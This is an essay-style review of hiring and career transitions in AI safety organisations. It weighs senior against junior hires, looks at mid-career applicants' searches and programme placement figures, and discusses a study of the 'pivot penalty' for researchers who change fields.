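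Senior managers need to understand AI safety because they make decisions on behalf of the organisation's leaders. If those leaders think AI could cause human extinction within ten years, they may want to spend money faster, or take more risks with publicity, than an ordinary charity would. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person could stand in for the leadership on such questions. A chief operating officer may therefore need to know more about AI safety than the payroll manager, despite usually having the longer career.

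Employers disagree about how much newcomers need to know about AI safety. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey told Barnes that an introductory course or a fellowship could be enough for work outside technical research. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also says that candidates don't need years of AI safety experience, and recommends BlueDot's own free 30-hour course. But a footnote to *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* says that the jobs it describes require more knowledge than a BlueDot course provides. In the comments, someone who ran educational programmes reported struggling with hires from outside the field because context mattered a lot.

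Experienced applicants also get mixed messages from 80,000 Hours. In January 2026, it told people who had managed teams of 30 or more that they could make a big difference without much direct experience of AI. Later that year, it warned that even someone with an impressive CV would probably need to learn about AI safety before getting such a job. Both statements can be true, because a person can understand AI risk without having worked on AI, but only the second prepares applicants for the likely rejection.

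The career-changers suspected that some hiring managers mistake a candidate who doesn't know the field's vocabulary for one who doesn't care about its aims. Some of their interviewees put commitment first, while others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown it. When a commenter worried that headhunting would attract uncommitted people, Kim similarly replied that a successful professional has little reason to make such a large change without caring about the work. That argument weakens as pay rises, and Kairos now offers up to $270,000 for senior posts in the Bay Area.

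Nobody has systematically compared hires with strong professional records but little context to hires with plenty of context but weaker records. The claim that weeks are enough seems plausible for specialist operations and dealing with outside institutions, where most of the skill comes from the old career. For a job that involves setting strategy, a mid-career entrant should probably plan for months of part-time learning before applying, and more on the job.

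### The case for hiring juniors

Kairos and Constellation think ambitious young people can fill many vacant management and operations roles. By their count, about 20 research fellowships train 2,000 to 2,500 people a year, while seven programmes for everyone else train about 300. In response, they set up the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in summer 2026 for 15 to 30 people. Participants meet experienced staff in the field, run their own project and get help finding a job. They argue that motivated juniors learn quickly enough to help even if transformative AI is less than three years away.

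Later in the year, Kairos (2026) reported that its most promising participants were starting to contribute in about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributed the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which led people to leave university or well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only a selected group, such as the top tenth of participants in its research programme, and only the time they take to start contributing, which is far short of being able to run an organisation. Kairos also had an interest in the result because it had just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to expand its programmes.

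A grantmaker consulted for the spring 2026 review, who had started in the job early in their own career, also preferred young, committed hires. The grantmaker said that employers rarely find experience and commitment in the same person, and that a senior person already in AI safety would usually have to leave other important work to make grants. Experience in political advocacy teaches less than people expect, because advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked. The same weak feedback makes it hard to tell whether young hires are doing well, which is a reason for caution in judging either group.

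According to 80,000 Hours, many organisations already promote early-career staff instead of hiring senior outsiders. This can cause problems. One person in the career-changers' study described operations staff who had no operations background and whose work needed correcting. Another described researchers who had become managers out of duty. A third had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to ask former staff.

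These weaknesses matter more as organisations grow. A founder can run a team of ten by knowing everyone and making most decisions, but at 100 people the founder needs managers who can run their own teams. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) argues that growth beyond that requires knowledge that can take decades to acquire, which the field has no time to teach its own staff. The author was a participant in the Generator Residency, so was not writing as a senior applicant who had been passed over. Kairos, which grew from three people to twelve in 2026, is recruiting senior staff and planning workshops for mid-career people.

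### AI tools and the value of experience

AI tools may strengthen the case for experienced hires. People in the MATS interviews said senior engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively than juniors. The seniors noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgement who could direct AI systems.

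Kidd similarly predicted on The Cognitive Revolution that, as AI takes over more technical work, the people who manage and support others could become the most sought-after group within a year or two. 80,000 Hours gives the same reason for wanting more mid-career professionals.

These are managers' impressions, and MATS didn't measure how much senior and junior engineers produced with the tools. Its forecasts also have no established record. Its previous report, by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews in 2024. When a reader asked how well that report's predictions had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the earlier picture still seemed broadly right.

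Cybersecurity offers a rough comparison. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports that adverts with senior job titles grew by 65% in G7 countries in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. This fits a shift towards experience, but it doesn't show that AI caused it, and fewer than one advert in twelve had a senior or junior title.

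The advantage may also shrink if AI systems become good at checking their own work. For now, people keep it by staying close to what they know. An accountant who becomes finance director of an AI safety organisation can still tell when an AI system has got the accounts wrong, but one who retrains as a programmer will be no better than a new graduate at spotting bad code.

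## What happened to experienced people who tried to enter

Employers say they are short of experienced staff, but experienced applicants tend to describe long and expensive searches. In mid-2026, the two career-changers who had studied management and operations jobs published a second round of interviews, with 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety or had already done so, and seven people who run or recruit for organisations in the field. The 18 professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in law, government, healthcare, technology and other areas.

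Most of these applicants had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. One applied for a post managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with the earlier work.

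Seven of the 18 at some point felt they could not keep up the effort. Three won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship. Five had begun to build something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. These groups may overlap, and the pair did not separate interviewees who had found work from those still looking, so no success rate can be calculated. Most of the interviewees came through the pair's first article, about problems in the field's recruitment. That article probably attracted people with bad experiences, so the interviews are much better evidence of what a search can involve than of how searches usually end.

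### Misread experience or weak candidates?

The pair's main explanation is that employers misread experience gained elsewhere. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations found outside credentials hard to judge. Candidates described interviewers who were early in their careers or who relied heavily on questions written by AI. One employer set a work test for a skill other than the main one in its job description.

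In the comments, a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, also reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. But public health staff regularly have to act on new problems with too little information, much as people in AI safety do.

In one organisation's work trials, by contrast, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly, while a candidate with a less obviously suitable background excelled by setting priorities, being thorough and showing independent judgement. Recruiters also complained of CVs that matched the advert too neatly to be believable, and one had interviewed applicants who could not talk about the experience they had listed. This also hurts honest applicants, because an employer who distrusts CVs has to rely on long tests or personal recommendations.

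A work trial is better evidence of ability than an applicant's sense of having been misjudged. But these trials took place at only one organisation, and the pair don't say how many people it tried out or whether the weak ones lacked skill or just knowledge of the field. The result is also a poor reason to avoid outsiders, since the candidate who excelled did not have the obvious CV. To settle the question, employers would need to mark outsiders' and insiders' tests without knowing whose were whose, then track how well the people they hired performed. No employer seems to have published such a comparison.

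Many rejections need neither explanation. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reading each one for five minutes would take 56 hours, and even 30 seconds each would take almost six. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. If one of them is hired, at least 19 plausible people are rejected, even if the employer judges perfectly.

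Employers could still decide faster. Seven of the professionals thought AI safety employers were too cautious in hiring, and some employers said openly that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept the occasional bad hire and worry more about leaving a post open. A small nonprofit has more reason to be careful, because one bad hire can be a fifth of its staff and its funders may see a dismissal as a sign of poor management. But that doesn't seem to justify taking eight months to decide.

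### Who gets hired without an advert

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, gergo (2025) describes talking to dozens of experienced people at effective altruism conferences. Typically, they had taken an introductory course and applied for very competitive jobs, but employers rejected them early and without feedback, even for jobs junior to their old ones. gergo attributes this to a lack of context. One skilled applicant for chief of staff at Open Philanthropy was rejected in the first round and understood why only after going to a conference and meeting the community.

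Context matters less in operations than in management, according to both the post and employers. The post groups communications, information security and some experimental research with operations, and fundraising, strategy and fieldbuilding with management. For senior roles that need a lot of context, gergo expects an employer to choose a less experienced insider over an older newcomer who may argue about which AI risks matter most.

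Commenters disagreed about whether this amounts to prejudice. One had often encountered the assumption that older people are closed-minded and hard to work with. Another, who had just turned 50 and worked for a careers service for mid-career professionals, had not encountered it and thought learning how the community communicates was much like adjusting to any other new field.

The post's guess is that people get 30 to 50% of paid roles without a public advert, through referrals, volunteering that leads to a staff job, small contracts that grow, or raising money for their own projects. Conor Barnes, who conducted the 80,000 Hours survey of hiring managers, replied that the share depends heavily on seniority. He estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones.

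These are only impressions, but Barnes is well placed to judge. If the estimate is right, a senior applicant who relies on job boards sees fewer than one in five of the relevant openings and competes with hundreds of people for each. This would explain much of the contradiction between what employers and applicants report. Employers ask their contacts, run out of names and conclude there is a shortage, while suitable people outside those circles never hear about the job.

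### Two searches

Jim Chapman, who wrote *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, is one of the few experienced entrants to have published detailed records. He was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience when he began exploring the field in 2023, and had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the career change, including about 140 one-to-one conversations. He assumed at first that little of his experience would be relevant, and did not consider operations jobs until about April 2024. In June 2025, after 50 rejections, he became operations director at MATS.

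One offer from 51 applications is a success rate of about 2%. That is above the 0.7% break-even rate for a three-year horizon in the earlier example, and close to the rate for a one-year horizon. But his search lasted much longer than six months, and people who gave up after fifty rejections are less likely to write about their search.

Chapman's records also help separate skill from context. His first 21 applications led to five work tests and one recorded interview. The 27 he sent in early 2025 led to seven work tests and eight interviews. He reached the test stage at about the same rate in both periods, roughly one test for every four applications, but got far more interviews in the second. By his own account, his core skills had barely changed, but he had learned the field's language and history and had met people.

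Chapman had done contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. He had also spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of Cadenza Labs, a research group he met through a programme for new organisations. Three of the references he offered MATS came from his search, and only one from his consulting work. This is consistent with the view that he lacked context, but also with the complaint that employers undervalue careers they didn't witness.

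Switching required unusually little sacrifice from him. He had savings, a supportive family, a reduced workload in his old job and no deadline. When a reader suggested that he stay in his job and donate, he replied that he had been ready to retire in 2024. He could have kept working and donated his pay, but he was not giving up 20 years of income, as a 45-year-old might be.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months in which Emily Marais treated paid web design as a side project while trying to enter the field. Marais volunteered for two AI safety organisations, leading the redesign of an events page for one and rebuilding the other's whole website. Advisers and people at a conference in London all said that the field needed these skills. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract. Marais doesn't give years of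 experience, so this may not be a mid-career case, though several commenters with long careers recognised the experience.

One commenter with over 20 years in communications had also heard that such skills were scarce, but had seen no sign of a shortage when looking for work. Another commenter argued that if demand for generalists were so large, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. The two organisations clearly had a use for a web designer, but that doesn't show they would have paid for one. Encouragement from advisers is also weak evidence of demand, because they lose nothing by giving it.

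Another reply came from a manager who wanted to hire generalists. The manager doubted the common advice to write in public, and thought candidates should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they were applying to do. But the manager was reluctant to put "senior" in a job title, fearing that it would put off talented young people and attract weaker older ones. When accused of ageism, the manager explained that the word suggests both age and skill, and that they wanted only skill. An applicant who leads with 20 years of service may be stressing something this employer doesn't value.

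Unpaid work leads to jobs for some people. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions* describes a client who volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised, and was later invited to join an advisory board. In one case the volunteering took an hour a week for three months. Another client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Successif advises mid-career and senior people on moving into AI risk, so it has an interest in telling encouraging stories, but it also warns clients against using courses to avoid approaching employers.

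Relying on free work favours people who can go a long time without income. Marais worries that organisations can exploit applicants who care about the cause and feel they ought to make sacrifices for it. A commenter reported that one of her mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income. Three of the professionals in the pair's study could afford the move themselves but knew others who could not. The people who get in may therefore be those who could wait longest rather than those best suited to the job.

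Short paid contracts would be fairer and give employers a better test than a CV. One commenter already connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help with a particular policy campaign. The organisation gets expertise it lacks, and the lobbyist doesn't have to give up a career or learn much of the field's vocabulary. For people whose skills can be applied to separate projects, this may be better than switching careers.

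### What the programmes report

Individual stories can't show how often a switch succeeds, but several organisations count what happens to the people they train or advise. MATS surveyed its early participants in 2024, and Richards reported the results. BlueDot traced people who had taken its alignment course. High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact help professionals move into effective altruism's various causes. Results for the first appear in *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program*, and the second advises management consultants.

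| Programme | People counted | Reported outcome | AI safety only? | Experienced people only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 72 | 78% working on alignment | Yes | No |
| BlueDot alignment course | 342 | 123 working on AI safety, up from 18 at the start | Yes | No |
| High Impact Professionals | 359 | 79 moved into "high-impact careers" | No | Yes |
| Consultants for Impact | Over 500 | Over 30 moved | No | No |

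None of these figures covers only experienced people entering AI safety. The MATS result looks the most encouraging, with 78% (often rounded to 80%) of the alumni who replied to the survey working on alignment. But only 46% replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% includes the 29% of respondents who were doing research independently, which may mean living on a short grant or on savings. About half of respondents were working or interning at an organisation.

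MATS is also very selective, making about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in 2026, according to an analysis of its selection process. Much of what its alumni achieve may therefore be due to the ability that got them in. In a 2025 survey covered by the same analysis, alumni credited the programme with better research skills, a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference. Experienced people also need connections and references, but the survey breaks its results down by intake rather than experience.

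High Impact Professionals comes closer, because its six-week programme is for mid-career and senior people. About 22% of participants had moved by May 2026, and the organisation counted another 167 who were taking steps such as skilled volunteering. But the moves include jobs at charities such as the Malaria Consortium and companies founded to donate the profits. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* describes the organisation's work as covering global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The success rate for those who wanted AI safety jobs could be well above or below 22%.

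Even the count of moves is provisional. In its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals removed a few that had not happened, and other programmes' totals may contain similar errors. Results from the organisation's directory of job-seekers are more sobering. In 2025 it reported 22 confirmed hires from more than 4,000 profiles, about one in 180, although some hires probably went unreported and many of the people listed may not have been looking hard.

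Successif's clients are experienced people interested in AI risk, so it could supply the missing data on outcomes, which somebody about to resign would most want. It has held over 400 advice sessions with more than 200 of them, but its account doesn't give the number who found jobs. BlueDot gives career-transition grants but does not appear to have published what happened to recipients at any level of experience.

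A placement rate would still not show that the programme caused the move. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, posted on the EA Forum, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Those that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on asking participants what they thought. Programmes could get better evidence with fairly little effort by tracing the last few people they accepted and the first few they rejected, since the two groups should be similar.

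### The pivot penalty in research

Far better evidence exists on what happens when researchers change subject, though it comes from outside AI safety. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, Nature, 2025) examines whether work does worse the further its author moves from earlier topics, using about 26 million scientific papers from five decades and a smaller set of US patents.

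They measured how far a paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author had cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. They then checked how often papers at each distance were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. About 7.4% of the papers closest to the author's earlier work reached that group, compared with about 2.2% of those furthest from it.

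The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over the decades. Researchers may change subject when their work is already going badly, which would make the move look worse than it is. To account for this, Hill and colleagues also looked at outside shocks, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew many scientists into a new topic at once. The penalty still appeared among those who had moved far from their earlier work.

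This is a serious warning for a scientist considering alignment research. If the same gap applied, highly successful papers would be about 3.4 times rarer after the move, so each would have to be worth at least 3.4 times as much as one in the old field to make up for it. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may well believe that alignment papers are worth that much more. The calculation also covers only work done soon after a big move, because a paper no longer counts as a pivot by this measure once the researcher has published in the new field for several years.

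Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, too. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study thought it had explored the benefits of changing subject too little. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals to define distance. If work in a new area takes longer to be noticed, an early count will exaggerate the penalty. A newcomer may also get fewer citations because few people in the field know them, and something similar happened to Chapman's applications.

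The result is a much weaker guide for managers and operations staff, who don't write papers. A finance director who joins an AI safety nonprofit does the same kind of work in a new field. A chief executive who must decide which research to back is in a position closer to the scientist's. Nobody has measured the penalty for either role, and a former scientist who moves into managing researchers might avoid much of it.
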